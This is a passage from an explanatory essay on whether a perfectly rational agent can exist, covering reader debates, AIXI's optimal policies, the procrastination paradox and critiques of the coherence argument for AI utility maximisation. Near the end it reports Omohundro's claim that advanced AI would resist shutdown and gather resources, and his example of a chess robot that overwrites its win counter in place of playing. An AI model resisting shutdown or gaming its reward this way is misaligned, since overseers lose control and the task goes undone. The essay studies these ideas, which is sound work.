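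dxu is right that the conclusion follows very quickly from the definition. That doesn't make the argument circular, since nothing in the definition says whether every choice has a maximum. It does mean that anyone who rejects the definition can ignore the argument. Another reader, Usul, accepted it but was unimpressed, because it seemed to say only that it is impossible to do the impossible. casebash replied that restating a conclusion in an obvious form is a way to prove it, and that plenty of other readers were still denying it.

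A reader called gjm saw no reason to adopt the definition in the first place. If "rational" means always taking the best option, no agent can be perfectly rational in the number game. But we can still say that one choice is more rational than another even if none is the most rational. In the same way, people can be taller than one another without there being a greatest possible height. casebash agreed about the comparison, but said that to him "perfect" meant more rational than any other agent. (As another reader pointed out, he should have said "at least as rational as", to allow for ties.)

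gjm's suggestion saves the word "rational" but not "perfectly rational". If naming a billion is more rational than naming 1, and the same is true all the way up, every choice is surpassable. The agents who make these choices might still be equally rational, but only if the third premise is false.

#### A conditional definition

Slider, the reader who compared the endless speaker to a wheat trader, proposed defining a perfect agent as one that takes a best option whenever there is one, which makes perfection possible. Slider called an option a "sucker" option if a better one is available, and noted that every option in the number game is one. A perfect agent may therefore pick a sucker option there, but never in a choice that has a best option. casebash replied that under his own definition a perfect agent never picks a sucker option, but conceded that other definitions give other results.

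Slider's definition is attractive because it never requires an agent to do the impossible, but it doesn't specify what the agent should do when there is no best option. Another reader, Silver_Swift, wondered whether it would make any practical difference if an agent took the best option when there was one and otherwise exploded. That agent is perfect by Slider's definition, and so is one who names 1 and remains in debt.

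We could exclude them by requiring a perfect agent to name a large enough number. Suppose someone who names 1 instead of a billion is less rational because she gives up 999,999,999 units of utility for nothing. Someone who names a billion gives up the same amount by not naming 1,999,999,999. Utility measures how strongly an agent prefers each outcome, so the second loss matters as much to her as the first. If one loss makes an agent less rational, so does the other, unless a certain level of utility is special, such as the level at which misery ends.

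The argument is weaker in the game below 100. A player who names 99.99 could have gained less than 0.01 more by naming another number. We could decide that such a small loss doesn't make her less rational without having to say the same of a player who names 1.

#### Reporting that there is no solution

Vaniver, who compared the number game to linear programming, thought the right response was to mark the problem as unsolvable, note why, and move on. A perfectly rational agent wouldn't claim it could find a negative whole number greater than 2 either. Silver_Swift objected that the agent still has to pick a number after doing this. Richard Kennaway replied that nobody has to pick anything, because the situation isn't real.

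casebash's answer was that there are two questions. If someone asks the agent whether the problem has a solution, she should say no. If someone asks her what she will do, she has no perfect answer. This seems right, and Vaniver's comparison doesn't remove the second question. There is no negative number greater than 2 for her to offer, but in the number game she has endless numbers to offer, and saying nothing gets her nothing. Kennaway is right that no real person faces this choice, but the universal claim covers imaginary choices too.

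Silver_Swift also suggested that a problem with no best solution is no worse for perfect rationality than a problem with several. The two cases differ because an agent with several best options can take any of them, and nobody could have done better. Kraay discusses an argument that even ties would be a difficulty for God, who is supposed to have a sufficient reason for everything he does and would have none for preferring one of the tied worlds. Ordinary standards of rationality don't require a reason for choosing one tied option over another.

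Another reader, jimrandomh, proposed letting the agent answer with an endless list of better and better choices. The list is optimal if, for every possible choice, it contains something at least as good. In the number game, "1, 2, 3 and so on" is an optimal list. This neatly describes what she would like to do, but the organiser pays only for a single number.

None of these proposals gives the number game a best option, so the single-choice claim remains false there. They also don't affect the class claim, because they don't change choices among finitely many options. They differ on the two remaining senses in which a perfectly rational agent might exist.

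| Proposal | Could one agent take a best option in every possible choice? | Could an agent be unsurpassable? |
|---|---|---|
| The definition presupposes a maximum (dxu) | No, but only because of the definition | Not addressed |
| "More rational" doesn't require a "most rational" (gjm) | No | Not if more rational choices make for more rational agents |
| A perfect agent takes a best option when there is one (Slider) | No, but one could do so wherever a best option exists | Yes, if nothing else counts |
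| Report that there is no solution (Vaniver) | No | Depends on how we judge the number she then picks |

### Who has to prove what?

One reader accepted casebash's conclusion but asked, "Nice. So what?" The follow-up post, *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, argues only that anyone who wants to assume a perfectly rational agent must first prove that one exists for the relevant class of problems. casebash says the assumption is safe, for example, when there are finitely many options, each with a measurable, finite utility. He expects similar proofs to be possible for many choices with infinitely many options, and conditions such as compactness and upper semicontinuity do allow them.

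casebash thinks the warning is worth giving because economists and game theorists assume such agents all the time. People who have relied on the assumption for years in cases where it works tend to expect it to work everywhere. They may then waste time looking for the answer to a puzzle that has none.

This conclusion is much easier to defend than the claim that no agent is unsurpassable. Kraay acknowledges that people who use the argument from improvability must show that better results make better actions, and that better actions make better agents. casebash's warning depends only on some choices having no best option, so it applies even for someone who thinks Jove is blameless or prefers Slider's definition. As casebash says, the question "What would a utility maximiser do?" doesn't always have an answer.

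For example, the shop owner has no best price when she can charge fractions of a penny. If an economist's model of her shop allows such prices, any result the economist derives from "the price a perfectly rational owner would choose" is unproved.

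## Which ideal agents in AI theory are guaranteed an optimal policy?

AI theorists have given the kind of proof that casebash asked for, at least for some of their ideal agents. The best known is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI starts with almost no knowledge of its surroundings and learns by acting and observing the results. It chooses among policies, which are rules that fix what an agent does after every possible history of actions and observations. So AIXI can be perfectly rational in the strong sense only if some policy is best.

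### How AIXI chooses

At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment determines how likely each percept is, given everything that has happened so far. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it gives each policy *π* a score that takes all of them into account:

*V*(*π*) = Σ<sub>*ν*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*ν*)</sup> × E<sub>*ν*,*π*</sub>[*γ*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + *γ*<sub>3</sub>*r*<sub>3</sub> + …]

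AIXI then follows a policy with the highest score. The symbols have these meanings:

- *ν* is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a program can compute, and some whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.
- *K*(*ν*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes *ν*. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth, so AIXI favours simple explanations.
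- *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t*, and *γ<sub>t</sub>* is the discount factor, which fixes how much a reward at that step counts.
- E<sub>*ν*,*π*</sub> is the expected value of the discounted total if the agent follows *π* in *ν*.

Suppose an agent could be in either of two environments, which are equally likely. In both, a safe lever gives a reward of 0.6 every day. A second lever gives 1 every day in one environment and nothing in the other. If a reward on day *n* is multiplied by 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, always pulling the safe lever scores 5.4. Trying the second lever first, and switching to the safe one if it gives nothing, scores 6.93 on average. An agent that maximises this average score will experiment when the expected benefit of the information exceeds the reward it gives up to get it, even though the formula has no separate term for curiosity.

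Some of the programs in the sum may stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can exclude them all, so the probabilities of the next percept may add up to less than 1. Theorists often treat the missing probability as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggest treating it as ignorance instead, with the agent assuming the worst about what would have followed. If the lowest possible reward is 0, each policy has the same value under both interpretations.

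### Why a best policy exists

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, lists three assumptions that together guarantee an optimal policy in every environment:

- The agent has finitely many actions and can receive finitely many percepts.
- Rewards lie between fixed limits, such as 0 and 1.
- The discount factors have a finite sum.

He takes the result from Tor Lattimore and Hutter. The proof relies on compactness and continuity, as the general theorem about best options does, but we can follow it without either term.

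Since the rewards and the sum of the discount factors are bounded, the policies' values have a finite least upper bound. We consider an infinite sequence of policies whose values approach it. There are finitely many actions, so infinitely many policies in the sequence begin with the same one, and we keep only those. Finitely many percepts can follow, so there are finitely many rules for choosing the second action, and infinitely many of the remaining policies share one. We keep only those and continue in the same way.

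The remaining rules, one for each step, form a new policy. Up to any given step, it acts like infinitely many policies on the list, so its value can differ from theirs only because of later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards after the first 44 steps make up less than 1% of the possible total, and this share shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. The new policy's value therefore equals the least upper bound, so no policy is better.

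Dropping any of the three assumptions can leave the agent without a best policy. If there are infinitely many buttons, and button *n* immediately gives a reward of 1 − 1/*n*, no button is best. If rewards have no limit, a single button might give a reward of 2<sup>*n*</sup> when pressed on day *n*. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, that reward is worth 1.8<sup>*n*</sup>, so waiting another day is always better.

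Leike finds the first assumption natural because a real agent sends and receives a finite amount of information at each step. The assumption rules out a celestial being who can name any number at once, but it allows a player who recites her number digit by digit, since she needs only ten digits and a way to stop. With such a player, the original number game violates the limit on rewards, while the game below 100 violates only the assumption about discounting.

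Wyeth and Hutter extend the guarantee to agents that pursue something other than a sum of rewards. They prove that AIXI still has an optimal policy if its utility is a continuous function of its history, meaning that events late enough in the history can change the utility only slightly.

### A button that pays more each day

Wyeth and Hutter also give an example in which no policy is optimal. An agent can press a button once, and pressing it on day *n* gives a reward of 1 − 1/*n*. The reward is 0 on day 1, 1/2 on day 2, and 0.99 on day 100. Without discounting, there is no best day to press, as with the EverBetter Wine, because the reward is always higher a day later. An agent that waits for ever gets nothing.

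Now suppose a reward received on day *n* is multiplied by 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. Pressing on day 3 is worth 0.729 × 2/3 = 0.486, on day 4 0.6561 × 3/4 ≈ 0.492, and on day 5 about 0.472. Day 4 is best because after that the increase in the reward is too small to make up for the delay.

| Daily discount factor | Best day | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.492 |
| 0.99 | 10 and 11 | 0.814 |
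| 0.999 | 32 | 0.938 |
| 0.9999 | 100 and 101 | 0.980 |
| 1 (no discounting) | None | Least upper bound of 1 |

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, try to guarantee an optimal policy even when the discount factors have an infinite sum. They require that, under each policy, the expected future reward shrinks towards zero over time. This condition is too weak, because the undiscounted button, which has no optimal policy, meets it. The expected future reward is zero once an agent has pressed the button, and it is always zero for an agent that never presses. The condition has to cover all policies together, so that after some day no policy can still expect more than a tiny amount. The button fails this stronger condition because on any day, however late, some policy is still about to collect almost 1.

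Discounting can also guarantee that an agent has a best plan every day, but not that it carries the plan out. Suppose an agent gives full weight to rewards today and tomorrow and none to later ones. Each morning its best plan is to wait today and press tomorrow. But the next morning it makes the same plan, so it never presses. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent with this two-day horizon that puts off a growing reward for ever.

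Lattimore and Hutter call such discounting time-inconsistent, and compare it to people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but choose the $100 when the 30 days are up. An agent that discounts by the same factor each day doesn't change its mind this way. If it plans on day 1 to press on day 4, it will still want to when day 4 comes. Programs that play chess and similar games often look a fixed number of moves ahead, which is the risky kind of horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter say serious trouble seems rare in practice.

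### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also wait forever even when it has a best option and no reason to prefer a later day. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe an agent whose only goal is to get a button pressed, no matter when. Each day it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice the next day, running the same program. Pressing today achieves the goal completely, so it is a best option.

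The agent reasons that if it waits, tomorrow it will either press the button or have a proof that it will press it later. It concludes that waiting is fine, because it will press the button either way. It reasons like this every day, so it never presses the button.

The agent's mistake is to trust tomorrow's proof, which relies on a proof from the day after, and so on without end. To accept that proof, the agent must assume that whatever its later self proves is true. If both use the same formal theory, the theory has to prove its own reliability, which a consistent theory like ZF can't do, by Gödel's theorem.

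The agent might instead use a different theory each day, where each theory proves that the next is sound. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that the theories in an infinite series of this kind can be true only in number systems that contain "nonstandard" numbers, which are larger than all the ordinary ones. The agent can then prove that it will press the button some day, but the day's number may be nonstandard, in which case the day never comes.

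An agent that reasons only in standard set theory avoids the paradox. It can't prove that its later self will reason correctly, so it can't justify waiting and presses at once. But for the same reason, it can't justify even obviously safe changes to its own program, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions:

- *A countdown.* The agent starts with a strong theory that vouches for a slightly weaker one, which vouches for a weaker one still. If it starts at level seven, it can rewrite itself only seven times.
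- *Limited trust.* Each theory in an endless series trusts the next, but only about claims that a finite stretch of events could refute, such as "the AI never destroys the world".

No number of idle days can refute "The button will be pressed eventually", so it isn't a claim of the second kind. Claims about discounted rewards can be put into the right form, because rewards after a late enough day can add only a little to the total.

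#### Can a program compute the agent's utility?

Abram Demski uses a similar button in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* to argue against the view that an agent's utility must be something a program could calculate from a complete description of the world. Pressing the button on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program could check the days one by one and output 10 when it found a press. But if there was no press, it would search for ever and never output −10, because however many days it had checked, a press could still come later.

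This preference is easy to understand, and there are many best options. But no program can compute its utility function, because a computable utility function of this kind has to be continuous and this one drops suddenly at "never". Someone who holds the view could welcome the continuity requirement, because it also excludes the undiscounted 1 − 1/*n* button.

Demski thinks we should allow the preference and drop the requirement. He argues that the agent doesn't need to evaluate whole worlds, only to track how likely it is to press eventually. Each idle day would lower that probability, so the agent presses immediately. He admits that when waiting brings a real benefit, the kind of agent he prefers might still procrastinate forever, because it can keep believing that it will stop waiting. A reviewer of the essay doubted that we need utilities that no program can compute, and thought we should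 understand the simpler case first.

### Beliefs about all programs and unlimited utility

An agent that prefers simple hypotheses, as AIXI does, may be unable to compare its policies at all if its utility has no upper limit. De Blanc (2009) proved this in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* for computable utilities that depend on what the agent perceives.

His earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), gives the main idea. Suppose the agent feeds a number into an unknown program and receives utility equal to the program's output. A program of *n* bits has a weight of roughly 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, but the largest output from programs of that length grows like the Busy Beaver function, much faster than 2<sup>*n*</sup>. As the agent considers longer programs, their utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so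 the expected utility doesn't converge to a finite value, whatever number the agent feeds in.

De Blanc's agent can't even use expected utility to tell which of two options is better, as a player in the number game can. This problem arises without an unusual offer like the St Petersburg game, because the agent's hypotheses about the world already include enormous payoffs.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this problem. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, care about something other than its perceptions, or have a utility function that no program can compute. For example, if the utility of a sequence of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility has no upper limit, but every policy has a finite expected utility. He suggests that limiting utility may be the simplest solution. AIXI's utility is already limited, because its rewards are at most 1 and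 its discount factors have a finite sum.

### A best policy that no program can compute

AIXI's optimal policy exists, but no program can carry it out. Similarly, the Busy Beaver game has a best machine, but no general method can find it. Some problems that no program can solve outright are still limit-computable, meaning a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although we may never know that it has settled. Leike proved that AIXI isn't even limit-computable.

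However, for any margin above zero, there is a limit-computable policy whose value is within that margin of the best. Ties between actions help to explain the difference. Suppose a program keeps improving its estimates of what two actions are worth. If their values are equal, the action with the higher estimate may keep changing for ever. A program that only has to be nearly optimal can keep its current choice unless the other action's estimate is higher by more than some small amount, so it eventually stops switching.

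Wyeth and Hutter's newer results concern the value of the best policy. Suppose utility is continuous and never negative, and a program can approximate it from below. If the agent treats missing probability as ignorance and assumes the worst, a program can also approximate the best policy's value from below. If the agent instead treats missing probability as the chance of death, this can fail when rewards may be negative. Wyeth and Hutter note that their result doesn't directly improve on the known approximations to AIXI's behaviour.

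AIXI also ignores how much computation its decisions require. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that even an environment with a short description may take a lot of computation to predict. An ideal that ignores this computation can't show what an agent gains by doing the work once and reusing the result.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed an ideal that takes into account the computer the agent runs on, and Fallenstein and Soares start from this ideal. As in Russell's bounded optimality, the options are programs, here limited to those short enough to run on the agent's first computer. There are finitely many of these, so if each has a definite expected utility, at least one is best, but this doesn't provide a way to find it.

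### Optimal according to which beliefs?

For AIXI, "optimal" means optimal according to its prior, the weights it gives to environments before it has any evidence. Those weights depend on the programming language we use to measure program length, and many languages would work.

Hutter originally ranked agents by the reward they could expect under these weights and believed, without proof, that this reliably ordered them by intelligence. He and Shane Legg later turned the idea into a numerical measure of intelligence. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, although no program can compute either AIXI or the measure.

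A bad prior can make AIXI behave terribly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", under which the agent is almost certain that departing from a particular policy would permanently end its reward. Suppose the policy is to sit still, which gives a reward of 0.1 at every step, and the agent assigns a 99% probability to the environment where moving ends all reward. Even if moving would earn the maximum reward of 1 in every other environment, the expected reward from moving is only 0.01 per step. So the agent sits still and never discovers whether moving would end its reward. Its policy is optimal under its prior, but an observer with different beliefs could see it missing most of the reward it could get.

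A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This criterion requires no prior, but it can't rank agents across all computable environments. Leike proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in that setting, even one that does nothing. He concluded that his results undermine all previous optimality claims for AIXI.

Thompson sampling can give an agent a guarantee that depends less on its prior. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. Leike proved that the value of this policy converges to that of the optimal policy for the true environment, if the true environment is among those the agent considers. The guarantee applies only in the long run, so the agent may do badly at first and make mistakes it can't undo.

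### Ideal agents that reason about each other

AIXI considers only environments that programs can compute or approximate in a certain way. These don't include another AIXI, so if two AIXIs interact, neither has a true hypothesis about the other. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the general difficulty in 1993, and game theorists call it the grain of truth problem. The problem is to find a set of strategies that is large enough to be interesting and contains the best responses of players who believe that their opponents' strategies come from the set. Each player's beliefs then contain a grain of truth about the others.

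Small sets are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Consider the strategies "cooperate until round *t* or until anyone defects, then defect for ever", one for each *t*, together with the one that never defects first. If a player expects her opponent to use one of these strategies, she has a best response that is also in the set. For example, if she expects him to start defecting in round 10, she should start in round 9.

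Larger sets run into an endless regress. If each player predicts the other by running the other's program, the first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. A player can ask whether a program will produce a certain output with probability above, say, 1/2. If the probability is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random.

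This freedom prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program is more likely to cooperate than defect, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A definite yes or a definite no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program cooperates half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answer.

With such an oracle, Wyeth and colleagues construct a set that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to every reasonable prior over the set. They prove that players with suitable beliefs who repeatedly play a known game eventually reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a chosen small margin by changing her strategy alone. Each player's strategy is therefore a near-best response. Players who don't know the game also reach such an equilibrium if they use Thompson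 sampling. Leike and others had published a solution in 2016, but Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike, say that it didn't correctly state or prove an answer to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

No program can act as a reflective oracle, but a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. The strategies the players need are limit-computable too, so a program could approximate them, though it could not calculate how close its approximation was.

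An oracle's answers can be consistent and still leave everyone worse off. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes an endless line of agents who each want a button pressed, either by themselves or by someone later in the line. Each agent presses only if the oracle gives zero probability that a later agent will. The oracle can tell every agent that a later one will press, and then nobody does. Each answer is consistent with the next, and checking any finite part of the line won't reveal the error. Wyeth and colleagues' results assume discount factors with a finite sum, so they don't apply to these agents, for whom a press counts just as much however late it comes.

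## What remains of the argument that rational AI systems must maximise utility?

AIXI maximises utility because Hutter defined it that way. In the coherence argument, some AI safety researchers have claimed that capable AI systems will come to resemble maximisers however people build them, because an agent that chooses in any other way wastes things it wants.

Omohundro (2009) published an early version of the argument in *AGI-08 Talk*. He counts a system as exploited if it loses resources without getting anything it values in return. For example, an agent with circular preferences may keep giving up resources to get back to where it started. Competitors in a market or in nature exploit only the weaknesses they have found. But Omohundro expects an AI that can rewrite its own program to look for every possible weakness and remove all those it can fix without using too many resources. It would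 end up behaving as if it maximised expected utility.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, expects any sufficiently advanced AI system to resist being switched off and to gather resources, even if its only goal is to play chess. He calls these tendencies "drives" and thinks they will appear unless the system's designers counteract them.

Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). One of his examples is a money pump for people who violate the independence axiom, as many do in Allais's gambles. They prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but reverse that preference when both chances of winning are halved.

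Imagine a switch is set to A, and a coin toss will decide whether the player gets the prize the switch selects or nothing. Before the toss, she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If she wins the toss, she pays another penny to move it back to A. Whether she wins or loses, she would have been better off leaving the switch at A.

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Unless an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
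2. Sufficiently capable AI systems won't pursue dominated strategies.
3. So they will act as if they maximise expected utility.

Here a strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

### When every strategy is dominated

The second premise assumes that an agent can avoid dominated strategies. Yudkowsky's player can do so by leaving the switch alone. In the number game, however, naming *n* + 1 dominates naming *n*, so every answer is dominated. Even a player with perfectly consistent preferences gives up utility whatever number she names. Avoiding domination therefore can't distinguish a rational player from an irrational one.

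Yudkowsky's player ends up worse off than if she had done nothing, unlike someone who names a billion, and a defender of the argument could point to this difference. But endless sequences of trades can cause that kind of loss even for an agent with consistent preferences, as they did for Eve. Arntzenius and colleagues also deny that Dutch books have any force in infinite cases.

### Wald's complete class theorem

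Yudkowsky writes that, as far as he understands it, the real argument for expected utility is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he doesn't know how to reduce to a simple demonstration. The theorem concerns decision rules, which specify what an agent does after each possible observation. A rule's risk in a state of the world is its expected loss in that state. A rule is admissible, or undominated, if no other rule has equal or lower risk in every state and strictly lower risk in at least one.

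The walker with two umbrellas gives a small example. We can turn her utilities into losses by subtracting them from 10.

| Rule | Risk if it rains | Risk if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the light umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Take the heavy umbrella | 6 | 6 |
| Take no umbrella | 10 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between the light umbrella and none | 7.5 | 2.5 |

If we plot each rule as a point, with its risk in rain on the horizontal axis and its risk in dry weather on the vertical axis, the first three rules are the corners of a triangle. She can reach any point in the triangle by randomising among them. The admissible rules are the points on the edge between "light umbrella" and "no umbrella", the only points where she cannot reduce one risk without increasing the other.

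A Bayes rule is one that minimises the average risk for some assignment of probabilities to the states. Taking the light umbrella is best if rain is more likely than not, and carrying no umbrella is best if rain is less likely. If the chance of rain is exactly 1/2, every rule on the edge has an average risk of 5. So every admissible rule here maximises expected utility for some probability of rain.

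*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) explains the geometry behind the general result. For fixed probabilities, rules with the same average risk lie on a straight line, or a flat surface if there are more than two states. We can draw such a line through the point for any admissible rule, with all the achievable points on one side. The slope of the line gives the probabilities for which that rule is best.

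Wald (1947) proved in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* that, under weak conditions, the Bayes rules form an essentially complete class. This means that for any other rule, some Bayes rule has a risk at least as low in every state.

When there are finitely many states, textbooks usually state two conditions. The set of achievable risks must be bounded from below, so no risk can fall without limit. It must also be closed from below, which means that if rules can come arbitrarily close to a point on the set's lower edge, some rule must reach it.

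The second condition fails if the walker must also choose a number *r* above 0, which is added to her loss. She can always do better by halving *r*, so the set does not contain its lower edge. No rule is admissible, and none is best for any probability of rain. The first condition fails in the number game. If we count *n* units of utility as a loss of −*n*, the risks have no lower bound, so the set has no lower edge.

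One part of the theorem still holds. With finitely many states, any admissible rule is a Bayes rule. But these two choices have no admissible rules, so this is true only because there is nothing for it to apply to. The other part is false here, because no Bayes rule exists to match the other rules.

The boundedness condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, someone who can bet any amount on rain at even odds can make her risk in rain as low as she likes, but only by raising her risk in dry weather by the same amount. No bet dominates another, and if she thinks the chance of rain is 1/2, all the bets tie for best.

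#### Infinitely many states

More can go wrong when there are infinitely many possible states. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) assumes that the set of randomised rules is compact and that average risk is lower semicontinuous. The second assumption is upper semicontinuity restated for losses. The paper also notes that a compact set of actions doesn't guarantee a compact set of rules.

According to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), Bayes rules generally don't form a complete class without compactness. A standard example is a thermometer whose reading is the true temperature plus a normally distributed error with a variance of 1. The temperature could be any number, and the loss is the square of the mistake. Always reporting the reading has a risk of 1 at every temperature, and no other rule dominates it.

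But her rule isn't best for any probability distribution over temperatures. If she expects temperatures around 0 with a variance of 99, she should report 0.99 times the reading, for an average risk of 0.99. With a larger variance, the gap between her rule's average risk and the lowest possible shrinks but never closes. To cover such cases, Wald also admitted rules that, for any chosen margin, come within that margin of the lowest average risk under some probability distribution. These are now called extended Bayes rules.

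This is a more direct problem for the coherence argument than the number game is. The agent follows an undominated rule, but she isn't maximising expected utility under any beliefs she could have.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

Wald's theorem starts with a number for each loss, so it can't show that an agent must have preferences that numbers can represent. The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes this criticism, among others, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He examines the theorems that AI safety writers cite and finds that none establishes the first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments are, but they restrict an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. Wald's theorem, also called the complete class theorem, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

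Thornley thinks completeness is the axiom an agent can most easily do without. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent her preferences.

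Such agents are open to a money pump, which Thornley credits to Ruth Chang. The owner of the egg and a dollar may swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. She has lost a dollar, although her preferences allowed both swaps but required neither. Thornley suggests that she can protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she then keeps the album rather than swap it for the egg alone.

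He argues that this policy never forces her to act against her preferences, provided that she knows which offers are coming, can predict her own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. If every later option were worse than the egg and the dollar, she would have foreseen this and kept them, so at least one later option is not worse. She can't prefer a forbidden option to that permitted one. Forbidden options are worse than the egg and the dollar, so if she preferred one to the permitted option, the permitted option would also be worse than the egg and the dollar, by transitivity.

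This reasoning works backwards from the last choice, so it doesn't protect someone like Eve, who never gets a last offer. But it covers the finite sequences of trades that real agents face.

One commenter replied with his own small theorem about an agent that assigns a price to every switch from one possible world to another. If no cycle of switches can extract money from the agent, its preferences can't be circular. He acknowledged that assigning a price to every switch already assumes completeness. Thornley accepted the theorem but said it rules out only circular preferences, not every way of failing to maximise expected utility. The commenter agreed, but thought it unreasonable to expect an informal description of a theorem to list every assumption.

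More importantly, they also agreed that coherence theorems alone can't establish that AI is dangerous, because someone must first argue that AI systems will have goals. The commenter thought there were plausible arguments that they will, but not ones based on coherence.

Yudkowsky's wording also allows a more modest reading, because he describes a family of results, each linking some way of "shooting yourself in the foot" to some kind of consistency. Thornley's objection doesn't refute those individual results, but together they don't show that every undominated agent maximises expected utility.

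### Would an AI bother to become unexploitable?

Bales (2025), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, rejects both premises and adds that the conclusion would tell us little anyway.

He notes that nobody has found an exploitability argument for the continuity axiom. The closest candidate involves an agent who would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk or any smaller one. This isn't a guaranteed loss, though it may look foolish.

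Bales disputes the second premise, arguing that the drawbacks of becoming immune to exploitation may outweigh the benefits. Company boards face fierce competition, but many still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even though each member's preferences may be consistent. This weakness does no harm unless someone can and will exploit it. An adversary can also use threats, lies or better information against an agent whose preferences are consistent. Maximising expected utility over a detailed picture of the world can also be computationally intractable.

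Bales also doubts that an AI with circular preferences would want to repair them in its successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack one of these preferences. The successor might prefer A to C and pay to swap C for A, which would make things worse by the original system's standards.

His last objection is that any behaviour counts as maximising some utility function. Someone who pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple might value each item differently at different times. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits Rohin Shah with the same point, that an agent could have a utility function that ranks whatever it did above everything else.

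Even in the number game, we could describe a player who names 1,000 as someone who likes 1,000 best. The game shows only that nobody can maximise the utility function that its rules specify. So we can use the coherence argument to predict what an agent will do only if we already know something about what it wants, and then there may be no best option.

#### A weaker version

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends the more cautious conclusion that coherence arguments reveal a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. Bales also allows that the threat of exploitation might push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they are likely to meet. He suggests that we could make useful predictions if we added evidence about which utility functions are plausible, for instance from studying how current systems develop.

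This version of the argument doesn't need a best option, because there can be a pressure towards larger numbers even if there is no largest number. But we can't infer from this pressure how far an agent will go, and designers may be able to counteract it, as Omohundro acknowledged.

Of the six main objections to the coherence argument, three depend on infinity:

| Objection | Does it depend on infinity? |
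|---|---|
| Every available strategy may be dominated | Yes, it needs infinitely many options |
| An undominated rule may not maximise expected utility for any probabilities | Yes, the thermometer needs infinitely many possible temperatures |
| An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid domination | No, three options are enough |
| Nobody has an exploitability argument for continuity | Yes, it needs arbitrarily small risks |
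| Immunity to exploitation may not be worth its cost | No |
| Any behaviour maximises some utility function | No |

The entry for continuity may be surprising, since the agent only ever pays a penny. No finite negative utility for the terrible outcome can explain her behaviour, because the risks she could face get smaller without end. If the smallest risk were one in a trillion, a very large but finite negative utility would explain it.

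### Machines with finitely many actions

A real machine can distinguish only finitely many actions, so it has a best action if each has a definite expected utility. If the machine will also stop after a fixed number of steps, it has only finitely many policies, so it has a best policy too. The possibility that no option is best is therefore a weak objection to the coherence argument when applied to a particular machine. Thornley's objection and most of Bales's still apply.

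However, if the objective has no ceiling, the machine's limits determine which action is best. Omohundro describes a chess robot that records its wins in an internal register and aims to make that number as large as possible. It can write in the largest number that fits without playing chess. That number depends only on the size of the register, and is 4,294,967,295 for 32 bits and about 18 quintillion for 64 bits.

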